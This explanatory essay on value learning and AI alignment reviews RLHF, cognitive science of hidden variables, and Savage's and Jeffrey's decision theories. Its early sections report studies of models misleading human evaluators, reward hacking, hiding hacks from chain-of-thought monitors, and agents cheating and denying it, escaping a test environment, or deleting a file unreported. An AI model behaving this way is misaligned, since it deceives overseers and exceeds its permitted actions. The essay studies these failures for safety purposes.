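In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect on real people. One model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. All earned more for correct verdicts. Each group judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

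For the questions, the researchers tried two training rewards, one learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and one from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

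| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Mistaken verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

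Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. The question-answering models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model had learned to write code that was harder to read and passed evaluators' tests despite containing errors. A detector that reads a model's internal activity did no better than chance on these models, though it had been nearly perfect at catching a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

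People would presumably have caught more mistakes if the time limits had been longer. But time is also limited in practice, because developers want AI to do work that people don't have time to check.

### What newer models do

The models in that experiment were small even by 2024 standards. Later studies have mostly measured reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring without doing the task properly. The scorer is often a program rather than a person, so these studies test the incentive to game an evaluation more directly than they test what people come to believe.

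Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can observe that reasoning too. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that an advanced model often laid out plans to subvert a task in its reasoning, and that a second language model reading this reasoning was very effective at catching reward hacking. Developers might then want to penalize the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

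A small training run at Google suggests how that could backfire. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run, which wasn't used for any released model, applied training pressure directly to the model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, but the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the direct pressure made the model mention its hacks less often.

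Like the forger with Ana's letters, the pressure changed the evidence (here, the reasoning) without improving the underlying conduct. Less direct pressure can have a similar effect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers penalized models for drifting too far from how they wrote before training. The models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

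In July 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. This matters for Ana's problem because asking is the easiest way for a person to correct a false impression. The same month, according to *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

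Yet some of the newest models seldom cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes tests by the security firm Gray Swan that ran each model through 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 percent. InternetUA reports a rate of 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The tests differ too much from the British ones to show a trend, but the wide gap between models is good evidence that reward hacking depends heavily on how developers build and train them.

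That is reassuring only to the extent that models behave the same way when nobody is checking. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule gains the agent $g$ in reward, and the monitor imposes a penalty $c$ with probability $d$, training favors breaking the rule whenever $g > dc$. Forging gains Ana's assistant about 0.14 over honest help, so a penalty of one point deters it only if she catches more than about one forgery in seven. Baum points out that further training can make an agent better at evading the monitor, which lowers $d$, and that an agent that can recognize safety training may learn to follow the rules only during that training.

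## Which hidden variables do people posit?

An AI that aimed at what Ana cares about, and not just at her beliefs, would need to know what kinds of hidden variables her world model is likely to contain. Cognitive scientists have compiled a partial list over decades of studying which unseen things people assume exist, how early in life they start to assume them, and how much these assumptions vary between cultures.

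### What infants expect

Infants can't report what they believe, so psychologists time how long infants look at things. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infants grew bored. They then stood a box behind the screen. In one event, the screen swung up, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the other, it swung the full 180 degrees, through the space where the box should have been.

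The infants looked longer at the full swing, even though they had already grown bored with that motion. If they had been responding only to what they could see, the shorter swing should have held their attention better. The psychologists concluded that the infants believed the hidden box was still there and expected it to stop the screen. On this reading, a five-month-old's world model already contains a latent variable, the position of the hidden box.

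A longer look is hard to interpret, though, because it could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026, *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*). Nobody fully understands why infants sometimes prefer familiar sights and sometimes new ones. An infant who was not quite tired of the full swing might have watched it again without any belief about a box. But infants in a control experiment, where the box stood beside the screen and out of its way, had the same reason to prefer the full swing and showed no such preference.

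Spelke thinks that expectations like these come from a small set of early systems, which she calls core knowledge. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2023) lists six, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry, and describes them as automatic and unconscious. The earlier *Core systems in human cognition* (Kinzler and Spelke, 2007) listed four and a possible fifth for social partners, and drew on studies of infants, adult primates of other species, and people from a variety of cultures.

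Each system has its own assumptions. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* summarizes two sets of them in its review of the infant research. Infants expect objects to be solid, to keep existing, and not to hover in midair or appear from nothing. They expect agents to have goals and to pursue them consistently and efficiently. They also expect agents to be solid, which suggests that they treat people as objects too.

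Susan Carey, another Harvard psychologist, agrees that infants start with some concepts, not only sensations. But Carey (2011) also argues in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* that children later acquire concepts of a different kind from any they started with. Mandler (2012) doubts that infants need separate innate systems, and proposes a single mechanism that interprets what they see in terms of paths, motions and spatial relations. This dispute is mostly about where the variables come from, since both sides accept that children soon divide the world into objects and agents.

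### Block towers

Older children and adults also know how these things affect one another. Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Intuitive theories*, treat this knowledge as causal models, written as computer programs with some randomness. A program for physics might contain masses and forces, and one for psychology might contain beliefs and desires. Running a program forward predicts what will happen, and applying Bayes' rule to what happened gives estimates of the hidden variables. Explaining how people acquire such theories is still a challenge for this approach. Gopnik and Wellman (2014), in *Reconstructing constructivism*, argue that children learn them from evidence, revising both particular causal hypotheses and the broader theories behind them.

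*Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) tested a program that simulates physics. Thirteen people looked at 60 towers of 10 blocks each and rated, from 1 to 7, whether each tower would fall. The program started with a slightly wrong estimate of each block's position, added a random force about as strong as a light tap, and simulated how the blocks would move under gravity. It repeated this many times and averaged the share of blocks that fell.

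The program's answers had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.64 for a simulation that used the exact positions and no random force. One tower was stable, but so delicately balanced that almost any small error or nudge would bring it down. Both people and the noisy program rated it among the least stable.

In later experiments, some blocks were ten times as heavy as others. Color told participants which blocks were heavy, but they had to work out for themselves what the extra weight would do. Two towers could have exactly the same shape but differ in which blocks were heavy. The program's correlation with people's ratings was 0.80 when it took mass into account and 0.63 when it treated all the blocks as equally heavy.

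People might reach these judgments without simulating anything. Conwell, Doshi and Alvarez (2019) found that a single visual feature was the best predictor of stability judgments made both by people and by programs reading the output of a neural network that wasn't trained to judge stability. They suggest that people get at least part of the answer directly from the image. But Battaglia and colleagues had found that combinations of geometric features predicted people's ratings less well than simulation did. A feature based on shape alone would also give the same score to two towers that differ only in which blocks are heavy. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* argues that people have a general-purpose ability to reason about physics, but allows that it could run on general rules instead of simulation. Such rules would presumably still need to refer to mass.

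Stability may affect memory as well as deliberate judgments. In *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers* (September 2026), Uddenberg, Kwak and Scholl reported that people's visual memory of such towers is biased toward physical stability.

### A student looking for lunch

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) applied the same approach to psychology in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their animations, a hungry student leaves an office to look for a food truck. There are three trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two parking spots, and a building hides the far one. In one animation, the student walks past the Korean truck, goes around the building, sees the Lebanese truck and turns back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that the student liked Mexican food best and had expected to find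 the Mexican truck in the far spot, even though no Mexican truck appeared on the screen.

The program that models this judgment assumes that the student sees whatever is in the line of sight, updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, and usually picks the action with the highest expected utility, where each step has a small cost. Let $s$ be the situation, $o$ what the student sees, $b_0$ and $b_1$ the student's beliefs before and after seeing it, $d$ the student's desires and $a$ the action. For a single action, the observer's conclusion is

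$$P(b_0, b_1, d, o, s \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b_1, d)\; P(b_1 \mid o, b_0)\; P(o \mid s)\; P(b_0, d, s).$$

The factors on the right-hand side, read from right to left, describe what the observer assumed beforehand, what the student could see, how that changed the student's beliefs, and what someone with those beliefs and desires would do. The last of these depends on both beliefs and desires, so the observer can't work out one without assuming something about the other. The student might walk past the Korean truck because they want Lebanese food and expect to find it, or because they want Mexican food and expect to find that. The student turns back on seeing the Lebanese truck, which rules out the first explanation.

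Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. In another experiment, 176 people watched someone search for food carts and judged from the route where the carts were, without seeing the carts themselves. The table gives each program's correlation with people's average judgments.

| Program | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
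| Assumes the person already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Assumes walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Uses only cues from the person's movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The movement cues predicted judgments about beliefs almost exactly as well as the full program did, so those judgments alone don't show that people reason about minds. But the cues did much worse on the other two measures, even though Baker and colleagues fitted 10 separate weights to the data in the first experiment and 48 in the second. Overall, the results are good evidence that people explain movement by beliefs and desires together.

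In the full program, the student's utility depends on which truck the lunch comes from, not on what the student believes about it. So people seem to think others have the kind of values Wentworth describes. That doesn't prove that people have such values. Baker and colleagues note that people may assume others are more rational than they are, and the analysis left out five scenarios in which no rational student would have behaved as shown.

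### How much someone cares

Ana's concern for her friend is itself a hidden variable in the mind of anyone who watches her send a parcel. Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, tested whether 14- and 15-month-olds infer such a variable, with 52 infants in each of four experiments. The infants watched animated shapes with eyes. One shape helped a yellow ball push a boulder uphill, and another shoved the ball and boulder back down. In a new scene, a wall blocked the ball's path and one of the two shapes moved the wall aside. Infants looked for an average of 20.9 seconds when the hinderer moved it and 17.2 seconds when the helper did, as though they had expected the helper to help.

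When a stranger took the ball's place, the difference disappeared (19.4 and 19.6 seconds). The infants seem to have concluded that the helper cared about the ball, not that it was kind in general. In another experiment, a helper assisted three characters, A, B and C, equally often, but when two needed help at once, it chose B over A and C over B. The infants had never seen it choose between A and C, yet they looked longer when it chose A than when it chose C. They expected it to choose C, probably because they had ranked the characters by how much the helper cared about each.

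The remaining experiment found no evidence that infants expect a helper to favor a character it had helped before over a newcomer. Pepe and colleagues suggest that the infants were curious about how much the helper cared for each, which is plausible but was not their main prediction. The effects in the successful experiments were moderate, so replications by other laboratories would be useful.

Infant research badly needs replication. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who gets in the way. If it held up, this result would be evidence of what infants like as well as what they understand. The ManyBabies Consortium, a network of more than 800 researchers, repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) found no such preference.

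McMillan and colleagues, who belong to the consortium, say it is hard to tell whether the fault lies with the original idea, the method or something else, such as the effects of the pandemic. Several of the consortium's other projects also produced null or reversed results. But its first project confirmed across 67 laboratories that infants prefer the singsong way many adults talk to babies. In July 2026, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* did find a preference for helpers. It used a scene with a ball instead of a hill and measured where infants looked instead of which character they reached for.

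The failed replication weakens the case that infants already value kindness. It doesn't count against the finding that infants track who cares about whom, because an infant could understand helping and still have no preference for helpers. But even their understanding may be limited. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025) tested whether 12-month-olds see helping as making someone else better off, and the results were inconclusive.

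### Variables that science has revised

People also posit things that scientists have since redefined or given up. One is impetus, a push stored in a moving object that gradually runs out. Hamrick, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Internal physics models guide probabilistic judgments about object dynamics*, describe an older view that people's everyday physics relies on mistaken principles of this kind. For example, many people in Michael McCloskey's experiments predicted that an object moving along a curve would keep curving once nothing held it to the curve. But *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* reports that later researchers traced such errors partly to how experimenters posed the question, and that people's predictions of movement are nearly optimal for most purposes. People may therefore rely on impetus more when they explain motion than when they catch a ball.

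*Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping* (Carey, 2011) also discusses heat, which is a subtler case. Seventeenth-century experimenters in Florence had a single notion that covered both heat and temperature. A warm bath has a lower temperature than a cup of boiling water, but it gives off far more heat as it cools. No single variable in modern physics corresponds to the older notion, so the question of whether the bath or the cup has more of it may have no answer.

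People posit similar variables in everyday biology. In the 1980s Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that doctors had altered to look and smell exactly like a skunk. The youngest children tended to say it was now a skunk, while older ones insisted it was still a raccoon, as if something hidden inside made it one. Psychologists call this an essence. Biologists recognize no single ingredient that all raccoons share. They explain the resemblance between raccoons by ancestry and genes, and the genes vary from one raccoon to the next. Kayoko Inagaki and Giyoo Hatano found in 1993 that Japanese six-year-olds often preferred to explain eating by saying that the stomach takes in vital power from food. Scientists have replaced vital power with many chemical processes.

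Many people's models of the world include spirits. Rita Astuti and Paul Harris asked Vezo villagers in Madagascar what still functions in a person who has died. The villagers were more likely to say that the mind does when the question came with a story about a tomb and the ancestors than with one about a corpse. The same person may therefore use different models of death on different occasions.

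### How much varies between cultures

People can start with the same rough sense of quantity and develop different concepts of number. Pierre Pica and colleagues reported in 2004 that speakers of Mundurucú, an Amazonian language with no words for numbers above five, could compare large collections of dots about as well as French speakers, but had trouble with exact arithmetic on numbers larger than four or five. The rough sense of quantity may well be universal, but an exact variable such as "37" seems to need a counting system, which children have to learn from others.

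For most of the other variables, the evidence comes from too few places. *Probing the Cultural Constitution of Causal Cognition* criticizes researchers for inferring universal concepts from a narrow range of children. The newer studies have the same weakness. In the first experiment by Pepe and colleagues, 46 of the 52 infants had a caregiver with a college degree, and Baker and colleagues recruited their sixteen participants through MIT. Even the preference for baby talk was stronger in infants growing up with North American English, the language of the recordings. People everywhere probably posit lasting objects and agents with goals, but experiments like the food-truck one have not yet shown that people everywhere combine beliefs and desires in the same way.

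### From what people posit to what they value

This research suggests that the inputs to a person's values are likely to include objects that persist out of sight, places, people with beliefs and desires, and how much those people care about one another. A helper without variables for these things would probably misunderstand most of what Ana wants. Whether machines learn the same variables is a separate question.

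Spelke's six domains leave out many of the hidden variables that people posit. Money, marriage and citizenship are examples. People will give up a great deal for them, but children learn about them from other people. The customer who wants a name on a spacecraft cares about something that no infant could conceive of. Even happiness is not one of the six domains, though a concept of it may develop from the concepts of agents and social beings.

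The list also doesn't show which variables people care about. Most of these experiments measure what people expect, and a variable can be essential for prediction without being an input to anyone's utility function. For example, someone stacking blocks uses mass to predict whether the tower will fall, but hardly anyone cares about mass for its own sake. The food-truck program doesn't show which variables people care about either, because Baker and colleagues assumed that the student wanted lunch and used the program only to infer which truck the student liked best.

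## Can decision theory define utility over an agent's own concepts?

The people in those experiments explained what they saw by positing lasting objects, beliefs, desires and hidden essences. If values take such things as inputs, a utility function has to assign a value to "my friend is happy" without first translating it into statements about atoms. Decision theorists have two well-developed frameworks that might allow this, which differ in how completely an agent must describe the world before she can value anything in it.

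### Savage's states, outcomes and acts

The statistician Leonard Savage published the better-known framework in 1954. In it, states are features of the world that the agent is uncertain about and can't control, and outcomes are the things she cares about. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. Savage's example is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. Gaifman and Liu (2017) examine this example closely in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*.

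| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

Savage's theorem starts from the agent's preferences among acts. She must be able to compare any two acts, and her preferences must not run in circles. When two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states must not affect her choice between them. If her preferences meet these and a few more technical conditions, there is exactly one assignment of probabilities $P$ to the states, and a utility function $u$ on the outcomes, such that she always prefers the act $f$ with the higher

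$$U(f) = \sum_s u(f(s))\,P(s),$$

where $f(s)$ is the outcome of $f$ in state $s$. The utilities are unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The theorem can extract beliefs from preferences because someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads more likely.

*Decision Theory with a Human Face* (Bradley, 2015) quotes Savage as saying that an outcome can be "anything at all about which the person could possibly be concerned". A friend being happy can therefore be an outcome, and it need not be described in physical terms. The difficulty comes from the theorem's other requirements.

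### Impossible acts and small worlds

Savage's proof requires the agent to rank every function from states to outcomes. Herrmann (2023) points out in *Naturalizing Decision Theory* that 10 states and 10 outcomes are enough to give 10 billion of these functions. Many of them describe acts that no one could perform. For example, one of the cook's acts makes a good six-egg omelette out of five good eggs and a rotten one. Gaifman and Liu accept that the cook could imagine this miracle, but they object that the cook must also rank it against the real options.

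When the economist Robert Aumann raised a similar objection in a 1971 letter, Savage compared such acts to construction lines in geometry. He thought an agent could say how attractive they would be even if they were never available. Bradley finds this unconvincing. Life insurance pays out when its holder dies, so one outcome of buying it is "dead, with the money paid". The holder would have to say how good that outcome would be in a state in which she is alive.

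Vaguer outcomes would avoid such contradictions, but Savage also needs each outcome to be equally good in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of lemonade, which is better on a hot day. "I drink lemonade" therefore has no fixed utility, and the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". Savage assumed that for every outcome there is an act that produces it in every state, so some act must deliver lemonade in hot weather even on a cold day. Gaifman and Liu prove that two acts that each produce the same outcome in every state are enough, as long as the agent only compares acts with finitely many possible outcomes.

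Adding the weather may not be enough, because the drinker may also care who shares the lemonade. Ideally, Savage's outcomes would describe everything that matters to the agent. He called a decision described this fully a grand world, and a coarser description a small world. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, he explained the difference with two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "Cross that bridge when you come to it". In a small world, it is always feasible to look before leaping. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reminds other theorists that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside small worlds.

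A small world also has to fit into the larger one around it. Bradley imagines someone who decides whether to buy health insurance by comparing the incomes they would have when sick and when healthy. A sick person may need money more than a healthy one, or enjoy it less, so the same income isn't equally good in both states. People with insurance may also take less care of themselves, so buying it can change the probability of getting sick. To fix the description, the buyer would have to add family support, public services, state of mind and much else.

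"My friend is happy" has the same weakness. It covers both lasting contentment and a good month before a collapse, and Ana doesn't value these equally.

### Values for propositions

In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a different framework, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the main theorem. Jeffrey replaced states, outcomes and acts with propositions, such as "it is raining", "my friend is happy" and "I send a parcel". An agent has a probability for each proposition and also a desirability, which measures how good it would be for the proposition to be true. Acts are simply propositions that she can make true. The propositions form an algebra, which means that if it contains $A$ and $B$, it also contains "not $A$", "$A$ and $B$" and "$A$ or $B$". If $A$ and $B$ are incompatible, their desirabilities must obey

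$$\mathrm{Des}(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,\mathrm{Des}(A) + P(B)\,\mathrm{Des}(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}.$$

Suppose that Ana's friend is about to move again, to a city where life will be harder. Let $A$ be "the friend is happy there and stays happy", with probability 0.3 and desirability 10. Let $B$ be "the friend is happy there at first, but not for long", with probability 0.1 and desirability 2. The desirability of "the friend is happy there at first" is then

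$$\frac{0.3 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 2}{0.3 + 0.1} = 8.$$

If Ana came to think $A$ and $B$ equally likely, the proposition's desirability would fall to 6. Desirability can depend on beliefs in this way because it is an average over the ways a proposition could be true, whereas an outcome's utility in Savage's framework can't.

$A$ is an average too, since the friend could stay happy in many ways. Bolker's theorem assumes that the algebra of propositions is atomless, meaning that the agent can always divide a proposition further, for example by how a coin would land. The division never reaches a complete description of a world, so Ana can value her friend's happiness without knowing what it ultimately consists of. Herrmann warns against making too much of this, because Jeffrey's framework doesn't require complete worlds but still allows a theorist to recover a utility function on them.

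Propositions behave differently from gambles because they already have their own probabilities. Herrmann would rather receive a billion Canadian dollars than have fine weather next week, but prefers "nuclear war or fine weather" to "nuclear war or a billion dollars". Suppose, using invented numbers, that war has probability 0.001 and desirability −1,000, fine weather has probability 0.5 and desirability 1, and the money has probability one in a billion and desirability 100. If the three are mutually exclusive, "nuclear war or fine weather" has a desirability of about −1, while "nuclear war or a billion dollars" has a desirability of almost −1,000, because if either war or the money comes true, it will almost certainly be war.

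### How little preferences reveal

Bolker's theorem also starts from preferences. Its most natural axiom, Averaging, requires that when $A$ and $B$ are incompatible, "$A$ or $B$" ranks between them, or level with both if they are equally good. The other distinctive axiom, Impartiality, concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose Ana is indifferent between incompatible propositions $A$ and $B$, and prefers a third proposition $C$ that is incompatible with both. If she is also indifferent between "$A$ or $C$" and "$B$ or $C$", she must think $A$ and $B$ equally likely. Otherwise $C$ would have more weight when paired with the less likely one, and she would prefer that pair. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result for every suitable $C$, and Jeffrey admitted that the axiom was there "because we need it".

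If Ana's preferences satisfy these axioms and some technical conditions, there are probabilities and desirabilities that reproduce them. But the numbers are much less certain than Savage's. Set the zero of the scale so that a proposition certain to be true has desirability 0. Then for suitable constants $a$ and $c$, the numbers

$$P'(X) = P(X)\,[\,c\,\mathrm{Des}(X) + 1\,], \qquad \mathrm{Des}'(X) = \frac{a\,\mathrm{Des}(X)}{c\,\mathrm{Des}(X) + 1}$$

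produce exactly the same preferences. The table applies this to Ana with $a = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, which works as long as nothing she can conceive of has a desirability of −10 or lower.

| Proposition | Probability | Desirability | Alternative probability | Alternative desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy, and stays happy | 0.30 | 10 | 0.60 | 5 |
| Happy at first only | 0.10 | 2 | 0.12 | 1.67 |
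| Happy at first (either of the above) | 0.40 | 8 | 0.72 | 4.44 |
| Unhappy from the start | 0.60 | −5.33 | 0.28 | −11.43 |

The propositions rank in the same order in both versions. But in one, Ana thinks her friend will probably be unhappy, and in the other, she thinks her friend will probably be happy, but she would mind much more if the friend were unhappy. An observer who knew all her preferences could not tell which version was right.

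The ambiguity disappears if there is no limit to how good or how bad things can get, or if, as the philosopher James Joyce proposed, the agent supplies suitable judgments about which propositions are more probable. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, consider the first condition artificial and object that the second gives up the tradition of deriving beliefs from preferences alone. The second objection seems minor when the agent is a person who can say what she thinks is likely, but it is more serious for a machine that can learn only from her choices.

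Mongin and Baccelli doubt that Jeffrey solved Savage's problems, because they think that calling states, outcomes and acts all propositions blurs distinctions that a real solution would have to keep. They add that Bolker's theorem needs a very special kind of algebra, and that the only justification for Impartiality is its usefulness in the proof. Bradley tries to restore the missing distinctions by building acts out of conditional propositions of the form "if this is the state, that is the outcome". But his formula for the value of such an act needs unique probabilities, which Bolker's theorem doesn't provide. These are serious problems for anyone who wants to rebuild all of decision theory on Jeffrey's foundations, as Bradley does, but the claim that Ana can consistently value propositions in her own terms needs only the averaging rule and ordinary probabilities.

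### A button that may never be pressed

Abram Demski brought Jeffrey's framework into the discussion of AI in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). He argues against a view he calls reductive utility, which he suspects many researchers hold without stating it. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and the utility function assigns each world a number that a computer could calculate to any desired accuracy. An agent that valued beauty or consciousness would then need a utility function with a built-in way to detect them in an arrangement of quarks.

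Demski starts from the agent instead. Like Wentworth, he counts quarks and the other entities of physics among the things the agent infers. Her beliefs and values are therefore no more about quarks than about tables, and Jeffrey's framework treats the two alike.

Demski also argues against the requirement that a computer could calculate the utility of a world. Suppose an agent can press a button on any day. A world is worth 10 if the agent eventually presses the button and −10 if it never does. Each world can be written as a string of digits, with 0 for a day without a press and 1 for the day of the press. A program that calculates utilities has to answer after reading finitely many digits. However many zeros it has read, a 1 may still follow, so it can't distinguish the two kinds of world, and this simple preference is uncomputable.

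An agent of Jeffrey's kind needs only a probability that it will ever press the button. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 for never pressing, 1/4 for pressing on the first day, 1/8 for the second, and so on. After $n$ days without a press, the probability that it will ever press is $1/(1+2^n)$. The expected utility is 0 at the start and about −7.8 after three days, and the agent can calculate it on any day. (With nothing to gain by waiting, it would of course press the button at once.)

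Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, answered this in a review published with the essay, using a counterexample that changes the probabilities. At the beginning, someone picks a computer program at random, and the button is pressed on day $n$ if the program halts after $n$ steps. A computer can calculate the probability that the button is pressed within the first thousand days, or the first million. But the probability that it is ever pressed is the probability that a random program ever halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no computer can calculate to arbitrary accuracy. Jeffrey's framework does not help in this case. Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions.

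This is a good answer to the argument about computability. Demski hoped to do better with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements a reasoner has not yet proved or disproved. But he conceded that if delay brings some benefit, an agent using this method might put off pressing the button forever while still expecting to press it one day.

In a later comment, Demski explained that he had conflated three points: beliefs can apply directly to events instead of worlds, utilities can too, and if they do, an uncomputable utility function looks less strange. Kosoy's counterexample affects only the third point.

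Kosoy agrees that defining values in terms of high-level concepts is a real problem, but thinks that Jeffrey's framework "only offers some hint of a solution at best". A full solution would specify the language in which an agent builds its propositions and how observations change their desirabilities, and would include a proof that the resulting agent behaves well. Kosoy also denies that a solution requires giving up utility functions, and has a formal model that keeps them.

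When an agent becomes certain that a proposition $E$ she already has is true, her new desirability for $X$ is her old desirability for "$X$ and $E$". To use this rule, she must first know which of her propositions an observation supports. Ana can tell, at least roughly, which ones a letter supports, but someone designing a machine would have to specify this. The rule also doesn't apply when the agent learns a new concept.

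### Richness and austerity

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein propose two tests for a decision framework in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025). Richness requires the framework to cover every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including propositions about herself. Austerity requires it to cover only what she thinks possible.

Savage's framework fails both. His agent has no probabilities for her own acts, and she must rank acts that she considers impossible. One such act brings about nuclear war if it rains tomorrow and peace if it doesn't. Jeffrey had objected to a similar feature of Frank Ramsey's earlier theory. To take such an act seriously, an agent would have to change her beliefs about what causes wars and weather, so her ranking would no longer reveal her original beliefs. One reader of the post replied that Savage's framework could pass the richness test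 if theorists stretched the meanings of "state", "action" and "consequence". Perhaps it could, but much of the framework's appeal comes from keeping the three distinct.

Jeffrey's framework does better on both tests. Ana's algebra can include "I will send the parcel" and "I will stop caring about my friend" along with propositions about the friend. The algebra also doesn't determine how she should choose. Jeffrey evaluated an act by the probability of each result given that the agent performs it, which can mislead when an act is evidence of something it doesn't cause. A theorist who prefers to use the effects of intervening, as Wentworth does, can keep the propositions and change the decision rule.

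Austerity depends on the agent's beliefs, whether or not they are true. Herrmann explicitly allows an agent who believes in gods, angels or magic. The widow who thinks her husband's ghost keeps her company can therefore assign a probability and a desirability to "the ghost is content".

Mongin and Baccelli see austerity as more of a defect. Averaging allows no proposition with probability zero except a contradiction, but a player in a game may need to consider what would happen after a move she is certain nobody will make. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein answer that much of this reasoning is really about the future. Someone who picks the emptier of two rooms and says "I should have picked the other one" may be learning how to choose next time. They accept that some reasoning about what might have been doesn't fit this pattern, and it is hard to see how their answer would help with a choice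 that comes only once.

### When Ana gains a new concept

An agent who considers only what she can conceive of will sometimes discover that she has left something out. Philosophers call this awareness growth. Bradley thinks standard Bayesian theory is essentially correct for people who are aware of every relevant possibility and have precise opinions about all of them, but people are seldom in that position. Bayes' rule moves probability among propositions a person has already thought of, so it can't give any to one that has never occurred to her.

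The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which Bradley later endorsed. Under this rule, old possibilities keep their relative probabilities when new ones come to mind. Suppose Ana thinks her friend is happy with probability 0.4 and unhappy with probability 0.6, and then realizes that people can also be numb. If she gives numbness a probability of 0.1, she lowers the others to 0.36 and 0.54, which keeps their ratio at two to three. The rule doesn't determine what probability she should give numbness.

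*Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) examines whether conservative rules of this kind can extend to new concepts. In a summary for a Stockholm University seminar, Stefánsson said that the rule isn't right in general, though he and Steele defend a more restricted version. Suppose Ana's friend has always written cheerful letters, and Ana first hears of a condition that makes miserable people write such letters. She should probably now think her friend is less likely to be happy relative to unhappy, but the rule would keep that ratio the same. A defender of the rule could reply that Ana has learned a fact about letters as well as a concept, and that only the fact should change the ratio, but people often learn the two together.

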